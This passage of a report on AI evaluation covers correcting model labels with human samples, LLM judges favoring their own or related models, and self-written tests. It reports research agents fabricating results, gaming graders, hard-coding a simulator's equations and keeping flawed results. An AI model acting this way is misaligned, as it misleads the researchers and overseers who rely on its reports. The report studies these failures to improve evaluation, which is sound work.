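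Model labels seem good enough for separating strong from weak systems when none of the systems is related to the labeler. How closely the rankings match those from human labels also depends on the metric. On *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese collection with 812 human-labeled query-document pairs, model and human labels ranked systems similarly by nDCG@10 and by how high the first relevant result appeared, but not by precision or recall in the top ten, which depend more directly on how many documents the labeler calls relevant. Generous labels can also reward a system for returning irrelevant passages. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) cites experiments in which models gave inflated grades to such passages when they were stuffed with words from the query.

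### Correcting model labels with a human sample

A pipeline can still use model labels if people also label a random sample of the same items. The sample shows how far the model labels push the score up or down, and the team subtracts that error from the score on the full dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this prediction-powered inference, and they trace its formula for averages to survey sampling:

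*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *f*(*X*ⱼ))

For accuracy, *f* is 1 if the tested model's answer matches the model-generated label and 0 otherwise. *Y* is defined the same way using the human label. The first average covers the *N* items that have only model-generated labels, and the second covers the *n* items that also have human labels.

Suppose Model A from the earlier example matches 86.0% of 10,000 model labels. People label another 500 items drawn at random from the same source. On those, Model A matches 435 of the model labels (87.0%) but 357 of the human ones (71.4%). The correction is 71.4 − 87.0, or −15.6 points, which lowers the 86.0% to an estimate of 70.4%. This is closer to the true 70% than the 71.4% from the human labels alone, because it adjusts for the 500 items being slightly easier for Model A than the 10,000.

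The 95% confidence interval is

*θ̂* ± 1.96 · √(*σ*²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + *σ*²(*f*)/*N*)

where *σ*² stands for the variance of the quantity in parentheses. In this example it is about ±3.7 points, compared with ±4.0 for the human sample alone. Ten thousand free labels have therefore narrowed the interval by less than a tenth, because the size of the human sample still limits how precisely anyone knows the correction.

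If the model labels are very poor, this formula can do worse than the human sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every *f* by a weight *λ*. At *λ* = 0 it ignores the model labels, at *λ* = 1 it is the formula above, and it is unbiased at any fixed value in between. The best weight in the example is about 0.6, which narrows the interval to ±3.5 points. In simulations with labelers that were right 60% to 80% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the weighted version's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the unweighted version's. Intervals based on uncorrected model labels usually missed the true value far more often than they should.

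Each tested model needs its own correction. On average, the correction is −16 points for Model A and +12 for Model B, even with the same labels. A team that applied A's correction to B would report 52% for a model that is 80% accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparisons between models are more fragile than single scores because a correction may not hold equally well for both models. If the items have fixed answers, a team can use the same 500 human labels to score every model.

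The guarantee also requires that the human-labeled sample be random and that the labeling model did not learn from it. The 15 expert-scored items in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* would not qualify, because the labeling model was calibrated on them. Neither would the human labels from the filtered condition in Upadhyay and colleagues' study. UMBRELA removed roughly 40% of the passages before the assessors saw any, so their labels can't be used to estimate how many relevant passages it removed. If the human labelers make mistakes, the method corrects the score only to what their labels would have produced, including those mistakes.

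### How many human labels a model can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind could achieve, even with unlimited model labels. They use "judge" for whatever supplies the cheap verdicts, including a model that writes the answer key. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts on a model's answers and the true ones. They proved that no unbiased method can make a human sample worth more than

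1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times its actual size. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers (and at least half the time), *ρ*² is at most one half. The human labels then count for at most twice their number, so the judge saves at most half of them.

The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and such a judge makes at least as many of its own. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge is wrong about 100 of its answers. The value of the judge depends on which 100:

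| The judge's 100 mistakes | *ρ*² | Human labels count for |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers and catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 1.80 times their number |
| Rejects 50 correct answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.25 times |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | no gain |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, but the last one is useless because it accepts everything. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many human labels a judge can save, and it doesn't guarantee that the judge will rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can misestimate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so without further information it can reliably order only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

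If a model is about 80% accurate, a team needs roughly 1,540 human labels to estimate its accuracy to within ±2 points. If the team also used a judge no better than the model, it would still need at least 770 human labels.

The savings in practice were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, and it stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, GPT-4's factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

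The limit is looser when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a team has enough data to train a specialized judge. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* of the tested model's mistakes, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/*ε*. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes could replace at most nine in ten human labels.

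## AI judges that grade related models

Essays, research plans and medical advice have no answer key, so their scores depend on the grader's judgment. People can grade a sample, but they often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers and agreed on only 66.5% of them. An AI judge is cheaper, but it may be related to the system it grades.

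### How a judge turns text into a number

A team that uses a judge first writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer needs, such as accuracy and completeness. The team then prompts the judge with the rubric, the task and one or more outputs. The judge scores each output, picks the better of two or ranks a list. The team combines the verdicts into an average score or a share of comparisons won, sometimes pooling verdicts from several judges.

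Some of the judges' errors have nothing to do with who wrote the text. Awuni and colleagues showed four judges every pair of answers in both orders, and the judges changed their pick in 55.4% of cases. A judge that follows a stable preference with probability *p* each time would reverse itself on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, which is never more than half. The judge from Google's Gemma family reversed itself on 78.8%, the rate expected from a judge that picks whichever answer comes first 88% of the time. Counting reversals as ties cancels this position bias but also discards any real preference on those pairs.

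### Judges that favor their own text

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own text above equally good text from others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told the source, and all three favored their own. The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries' quality, but they could compare the judges with each other. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in the same pairs 55% of the time, the two judges must be applying different standards.

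Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models recognized their own writing. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from the others 73.5% of the time, and fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Models that were better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly, but the team acknowledges that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

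A judge may also pick its own bad answer because it can't tell good from bad on that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured how strongly the judge voted for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, which leaves 19 points of self-preference.

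Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found by earlier methods exceeded this control. In the news summary experiments, none of it did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries by 18 to 23 points more than their own inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this control depends on a model related to both judges.

After controlling for quality, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found no significant self-preference on any criterion among ten models that judged one another's selections, although the judges varied considerably. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and for everyone else's, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that much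 of the self-preference of capable models is deserved. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they did err, they favored their own wrong answers more.

Evidence of self-preference is much stronger in the newest models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The team compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing better answers doesn't by itself make a model look biased. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

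| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Difference in places | Difference in rubric score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The average places, which follow from the win rates that Ansari and colleagues report, show why the choice of measure matters. Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them much higher, which can happen if it scores everyone strictly. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also placed them high, at about 2.0. Opus could therefore raise its own place by only about one, and it raised it by nearly that much.

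Ansari and colleagues have different judges grade the same answer, whereas Roytburg and colleagues have the same judge grade answers from different authors, which may explain part of the conflict. A model inclined to recommend a certain treatment will also rank answers that recommend it highly, whoever wrote them. This is a mistake only if the treatment is wrong, and the physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete. In either case, the agreement between answer and verdict isn't independent evidence, because the same inclination produced both.

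Judges also favor text from related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models, with no judge grading its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other three, so both families gained 7.6 points from their own judge. The average gain across the four families was 6.7 points, and it persisted when the team used human verdicts to control for quality. Comparing one judge's scores across families is misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest. On that comparison, the Qwen judge appears to have a 16-point bias because it gave other families' answers 46.0% on average, while the Yi judge appears to have none because it gave them 50.1%.

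AI judges may score related models higher partly because their text is more familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the family effect in the statistical model by 61%. Another factor could still both make the text more predictable and raise its score.

### Judges that favor their students

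Preference leakage occurs when an AI judge favors a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers and had the three original models judge the fine-tuned copies in pairs.

Write *W*(*i*, *j*) for student *i*'s win rate when teacher *j* is the judge. A student's relative gain from its own teacher is

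(*W*(*i*, *i*) − *W̄*(*i*)) / *W̄*(*i*)

where *W̄*(*i*) is its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. The leakage score is the average of this gain for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. The measure holds the students' answers fixed, though it assumes that the two teachers judge equally well.

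With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen 2.5 14B as the student. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both pairs that showed it included Gemini, and three teachers are too few to establish how common it is.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the team also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher. The score fell from 23.6% with the same model to 8.9% with another model from the same series and 2.8% with one from a different series by the same company. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers that the students learned from, instead of writing them.

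The judges were mostly no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had picked up something distinctive from their teachers. A research agent that uses the same model to generate training data and to grade the result repeats this setup. Leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Similarly, BAITBENCH, whose judges knew the planted fault and saw the hidden score, found no significant favoritism toward models from the judge's own family.

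### Revising until the judge approves

Even an unrelated judge stops being independent if the system trains or revises its work against that judge's verdicts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

*J* = *r* + *B* + *ε*

where *r* is the true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and *ε* is noise. Reward hacking occurs when optimization increases the average *B*. If the judge favors long answers, for example, *B* grows as the system learns to write longer ones.

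*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the effect by having two judges grade the same responses every 20 training steps. One supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all its scores by a constant, so the gap between the two judges' scores can widen only if something changes during training. But the comparison misses biases the judges share, such as a preference for length, because longer answers would then raise both scores together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, in which three leading models from different companies must all agree that an answer meets a criterion.

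Reward hacking can also happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model wrote an essay, graded it under a second prompt and revised it in a loop. Human annotators graded the essays by the same criteria, and a significant divergence between their scores and the model's counted as reward hacking.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) had an AI reviewer guide an agent through repeated revisions of 30 papers. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, and the number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to 30. Because the same reviewer suggested the changes and scored the results, some of the gain may come from fitting the papers to its scoring rather than improving them. Some may also be due to chance, because the final figures use each paper's highest-scoring revision.

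*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used one Qwen model as both reviewer and editor for 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. Ten rounds of automated editing could raise the overall score for 36% of them. The AI reviewers also predicted human scores poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 missed the average human score by 0.76 points across prompts, while always guessing 2.5 would have missed by 0.68. Human reviewers of the same paper also agreed only weakly with each other, with a correlation of 0.26.

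Revision can also bring real improvement. *LLM-REVal* (2025) checked 22 papers by hand before and after AI-guided revision, and the human checkers' findings were consistent with the higher scores. But some papers kept low scores even after six rounds, and most of these were about risks or the limits of a method. Human experts had given them average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and a leading conference had accepted several. An agent whose work is scored by this kind of reviewer would learn to avoid reporting limitations.

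### The automated reviewer as a research score

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ResearchArena to see how good agents' papers are. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. After each stage, the agent reviewed its own work and, if the score fell below a threshold, revised it for up to three rounds.

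An automated reviewer from Stanford, which read only the papers, gave those by Claude Code an average score of 5.45. Its averages for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, were 5.34 for rejected papers and 5.59 for accepted ones. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results. The average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's.

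The researchers also inspected all the papers and their files themselves, and found three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated results: the paper doesn't match the code or outputs | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Underpowered experiments: too few datasets, models or repeats | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution differ: planned parts are missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

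One Claude Code paper reported tests on 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. The results in a Kimi Code paper came from adding random variation to numbers written into the code. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

The inspection is stronger evidence than the drop in scores, because the two sets of reviews also used different reviewers. The average scores that the agents gave one another show how much this matters:

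| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access to the files, all three agents would have scored higher than they did on the papers alone. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer was and how well each author's papers did overall, all three agents rated their own papers slightly higher than expected, by about 0.3 points for Claude Code, 0.6 for Codex and 0.2 for Kimi Code. This was true of Kimi Code even though it gave its own papers its lowest scores. These differences are small next to the 2.8 points between the strictest and most lenient reviewers.

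When Kimi Code reviewed its own research ideas, it scored them higher after every round of revision, by an average of 3 points. But its finished papers came last in both outside reviews and had the most fabricated results.

### Changing the judge or hiding the author

A judge from another model family avoids the family effect and most of the leakage that Li and colleagues measured. It can still favor long answers or the answer shown first, and two capable models from different companies often make the same errors.

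Excluding related judges can also distort a comparison if the remaining judges differ in strictness. In ResearchArena, Claude Code scores about 4.6 and Codex about 4.5 when all three reviewers are counted. When agents can't review their own papers, Codex leads by 4.85 to 4.55, mainly because Codex is the strictest reviewer and no longer scores its own work. A team that excludes judges this way therefore has to adjust for strictness.

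Hiding the author's name does not always stop an AI judge from favoring its own output. Ansari and colleagues' judges showed strong self-preference without names, and revealing the names on 200 of the questions slightly lowered it, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Names can still influence some judges. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name.

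An answer can still carry its model's style after the model's name is removed. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the student models' answers to remove stylistic cues, which lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Paraphrasing did not help in their separate test on pairs of answers that people had judged. GPT-4 wrongly picked the related student's answer more often than it made the opposite mistake, by 17.8 percentage points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after.

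Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had found long reasoning effective. But Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their control, and Qwen judges often became more biased.

### When a panel helps

A panel helps most when its members' faults differ. Averaging three reviewers in ResearchArena reduces the effect of one very strict or lenient reviewer. Averaging also dilutes self-preference, so GPT-5.6 Sol's bias of 2.94 places shrinks to about 0.37 when Sol is one of eight judges. A panel is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best, since Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge.

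The mix of judges can still affect the outcome. Awuni and colleagues found that a balanced panel and a panel with one judge from the same model family as one candidate reached different outcomes on 18.5% of comparisons.

Averaging the votes of a panel doesn't remove errors that the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested its panel on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people for each item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a panel of equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of items.

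Adding more judges won't remove a bias that they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked AI judges and people to rate how wordy models were. The judges' ratings correlated with the actual length of the text at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This suggests that judges react to length in a way that people don't, though tracking length closely isn't a fault in itself. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher, even after they accounted for its author.

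### Calibrating on human verdicts

The correction that worked best for Li and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's judgments using a separate set of examples with human verdicts. It cut the difference between the two kinds of mistake from 17.8 points to 7.3. An automatic version without that set increased the difference to 20.7 points.

Such a correction applies only to one judge and the kind of text people checked. If an agent revises its work to raise that judge's scores, *B* can grow beyond what the human sample measured, making the old correction too small. The team then needs new verdicts on the revised work from people who haven't seen the judge's scores.

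## Test sets and simulations made by the system under test

An independent judge can't make a test fair if the system under test, or a closely related system, wrote the questions. The same problem arises when a research agent tests its own method on data it simulated.

A test written by the model it scores can mislead even if every answer in the key is right. Suppose a model answers 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions correctly, and the real exam has equal numbers of both. Its expected score is 70%. If the model writes its own test and makes four in five questions algebra, its expected score rises to 82%. It would then rank above a rival that gets 75% on both subjects, even though the rival would do better on the real exam.

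The agent's errors can also enter the answer key, as they do with model-generated labels. Simulated data follow whatever formula the agent wrote into the simulator. If the method being tested assumes the same formula, the test can't show how the method copes when real data depart from that formula.

### Tests that favor the model that wrote them

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. The tests differed in difficulty, so the team divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus its ratio on a human-made test. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 7 percentage points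 of accuracy.

To find the cause, the team measured how much a model gained when it supplied only one part of the test:

| Part supplied by the tested model | Gain, mathematics | Gain, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The gains overlap, so they add up to more than the total self-bias. The answer key accounts for 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, so most of the advantage comes from a model agreeing with its own wrong labels. The figures for the choice of questions are less certain because the team used OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of people, to reword and label the models' questions. Two of the seven models were also from OpenAI.

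*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the bias is large enough to change a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages in which models are less fluent. All three then translated every passage into English. The team ranked the translations and compared each model's average rank on its own passages with its average rank on the other two models' passages.

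When an automatic metric unrelated to the three models scored the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on passages it had written. When the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The comparison included no human rankings, so it can't reveal a bias that all three models share.

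The advantage seems to come from the passages each model writes. When Gemini had to write a reference translation along with each Bemba passage, its average translation error fell from 8.49 to 2.73 on the metric's scale, which suggests that it chose passages it could translate. The models also repeated themselves, and in 22.3% of Gemini's passages at least ten short word sequences recurred. Models translated their own garbled text better than their rivals did. Xu and colleagues also compared the 50 passages most similar to the author's other work with the 50 least similar. Under the automatic metric, the author's advantage was smaller on the less similar passages for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

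The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. On a test of open-ended chat in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude ranked themselves about where the others ranked them. GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others did, roughly as it had in Bemba. Its tests also ranked the other two slightly higher, which is possible because answers can tie. The three models also agreed on the order of three weaker open-weight models. A model's own test may therefore be good enough to rank clearly weaker models, but not to compare that model with its closest rivals.

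Pooling tests written by several models reduces the bias. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, self-bias fell to 0.031 with three models writing the tests and 0.008 with seven. Much of this drop is dilution, since a model that wrote a third of the items keeps about a third of its advantage. With the team's full procedure, which also corrected labels and gave less weight to the more biased tests, the average correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. A model that wrote none of the items would still be at a slight disadvantage against those that did.

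### A simulation that shares the method's formula

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research questions, taken mostly from recent papers, and withheld the papers' conclusions. The agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, write a report and review it. The team tested eight combinations of model and agent software on every question, for a total of 800 runs.

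In one run, an agent using MiniMax M3 studied how to classify noisy signals with a neural network. It generated the signals itself from a formula with one exponential for the rise and another for the decay:

*V*(*t*) = *A* · (e^(−*t*/*τ*₂) − e^(−*t*/*τ*₁))

Each class had its own ranges for the height *A* and the time constants *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, and the agent added noise to every signal. It then tried several improvements, one of which was to fit the same formula to each noisy signal and give the network the fitted curve as its input. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%. The original paper had reported the same gain of 28.8 points, and the agent read the match as replication.

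The gain came from how the agent had made the data. The class determined the likely values of *A*, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, those values determined the clean signal, and noise partly hid that signal. Fitting the formula reversed these steps by removing much of the noise and recovering the values that distinguished the classes, which made the network's task easy. The simulated signals followed the formula exactly, but fitting it to real signals would help only to the extent that they follow it too.

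The agent chose the noise and the ranges, which determine how much a fit can help, so even an exact match with the gain reported in the original paper adds almost no support. The paper may still be right about the gain.

A solver can also copy the formula behind somebody else's simulation. In another run, an agent using GLM-5.2 had to learn to forecast the chaotic system Lorenz-96 from noisy observations. The agent wrote the system's standard equations into its program, with the same constant and time step that had produced the test data. Its error was exactly zero, compared with 0.21 for the best published method. Fei and colleagues' AI judge ruled the run invalid because the agent had learned nothing from the observations.

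### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians named this problem the "inverse crime" decades ago. In an inverse problem, researchers infer a hidden cause from its measured effects, such as the shape of an object from the sound waves it scatters. They often test their methods on simulated measurements. According to *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018), the mathematicians Colton and Kress used the name for simulating the data with the same model that the method then uses to infer the cause. They wanted the program that generates the data to have "no connection" to the one that solves the problem. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) warns that using the same model for both can make a method's error artificially low.

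One of Wirgin's examples shows how. Suppose a hidden quantity *p* produces the measurement

*d* = *a*₁*p* + *a*₂*p*²

but the solver assumes that *d* = *a*₁*p*. Its estimate is then *p* + (*a*₂/*a*₁)*p*², and its relative error is |(*a*₂/*a*₁)*p*|. If *a*₂/*a*₁ is 0.3 and *p* is 0.5, the estimate is 15% too high. If the researchers simulate the data with the solver's own simpler equation, the estimate equals *p* every time, and the test shows no error at all.

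Wirgin nevertheless argues against a ban. An accurate solver has to resemble the system it describes, so insisting on "no connection" can mean using a worse solver. A test that shares the solver's equations can also reveal problems. For example, a solver that locates a mirror from a reflected wave of one frequency finds the true position along with infinitely many false ones at regular intervals. Repeating the measurement at a second frequency identifies the true one. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on a medical imaging technique that uses electric currents, likewise treats a test with shared equations as a natural first check, because a program that can't recover its own simulated image probably has a bug. Passing is much weaker evidence that the program works, since the simulated data don't reflect any of the ways reality differs from the model.

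The usual precaution is to change the numerical method. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026) simulates its measurements on a finer grid than the solver uses. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method on data from one numerical scheme and tests it on data from less precise ones. These changes expose a method that relies on the quirks of one program, but they leave the underlying equations the same, so they wouldn't reveal the missing *a*₂ term in Wirgin's example.

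Researchers sometimes argue that a shared simulation is still fair for comparing methods, even if the absolute scores are too good. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) makes this case for networks that restore images. The networks differed only in the error measure used to train them, and their ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the amount of blur in the test data. This argument doesn't apply to the MiniMax agent's comparison, because only the version with the fitting step used the simulator's formula, which gave it an advantage over the others.

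### How often research agents validate in a circle

An AI judge read the code, logs, data and report from each of Fei and colleagues' 800 runs and labeled the failures it found:

| Failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent noticed a serious flaw but didn't fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
| Circular validation or reliance on a shortcut | 552 | 69.0% |
| The right result for the wrong reason | 350 | 43.8% |
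| Fitting to the grader or leaking test data | 81 | 10.1% |

The rate of circular validation ranged from 64% to 74% across the eight combinations. This category covers other shortcuts besides simulating evidence, so the 69% isn't the share of agents that simulated their own.

The judge's setup may also have inflated the counts. Its instructions called for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and a program rejected reports that listed too few and required more on the next attempt. On 50 runs that people had also labeled, 85.4% of the judge's findings matched theirs, and it caught 80.7% of the failures they had found. These figures are averages over 45 kinds of failure, so they don't establish how accurate the count is for circular validation.

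An agent can notice a flaw in its work and still report the result. One agent using Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives, and set the reliability of payment at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives. In the simulation, the cooperatives included more farmers. The agent acknowledged in its own review that its assumptions had produced the gap, but it kept the result in the report. Readers of that report could at least find the acknowledgment, but two AI scientist systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes used invented data without mentioning it.

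An agent can just as easily make a simulation that refutes a hypothesis. One agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro generated signals for detecting when an object slips. The first data were so easy that accuracy reached 100%. The agent then made the slip signal several times weaker, reported that no model could exceed 85% accuracy, and concluded that the hypothesis was refuted. In its report, the agent raised the possibility that the data were too hard but dismissed it for reasons that didn't address the problem.

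### One model as author, solver and judge

AutoBenchmark, a system built at Meta, gives a single model almost every role in making a test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had the company's Muse Spark 1.1 write tests for research agents, attempt them, grade the answers and judge the quality of the tests. A smaller Muse model also attempted them. Each test had ten tasks, and Muse Spark 1.1 had ten rounds to make it harder. Each new round started from the version on which Muse Spark had scored lowest, among those that had passed the quality review.

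The procedure favors tests on which Muse Spark does badly, which reverses the author's usual advantage. But it could also favor broken or impossible tasks, since those produce low scores too. To guard against this, the author's reference solution had to score at least 0.9 before any solver attempted a version. But the author also wrote the grading criteria, so a passing solution could still contain the same mistake as the criteria.

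As a control, the team used two outside solvers and never showed the author their results. Nvidia's Nemotron attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted the final selection.

| Test | Human direction | Muse Spark | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

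Claude scored 98.0 on the test that Muse Spark made unaided and 65.9 on one made with detailed human direction. These tests cover different subjects, so the 32-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the direction alone. On Rebuttal Bench, which covers whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, more detailed direction lowered Claude's score by 17.2 points. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the drop was 6.3 points. Each test has only ten tasks, so a single task can change the score by up to 10 points.

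Choosing the version with the lowest Muse Spark score also favors versions on which Muse Spark scored low by chance. This doesn't explain Nemotron's low score, because Nemotron wasn't used in the selection.

The clearest evidence for human direction comes from a third subject, repairing training code that runs without errors but gives poor results. After five rounds, the team split one run in two. In one copy, a person told the author to use longer jobs, complete source files and tests of the program's behavior. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the version selected from the directed copy and 83.8 on the version from the unaided copy. Both copies had the same subject and sources, but the team made only one such split.

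The quality reviews found faults that could not be seen in the scores. Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions of the unaided test, but the review failed the first version on all five criteria and the third on two. In one test, the judge read the files and found that supposedly neutral evidence contained notes giving away the answers, such as a remark that a table left out the models a reviewer had asked for. The solvers' near-perfect scores could also have come from a test that was too easy. In another case, a file the author had cited as a textbook chapter was a copy of a website's homepage.

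Low scores could mislead too. One version of Rebuttal Bench had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the review because its tasks weren't feasible. These cases show that Muse Spark can find some of its own faults when it reads the files, but not how many it misses. An error it can't recognize could get past the author, the solver and the judge.

### When a synthetic test is sound

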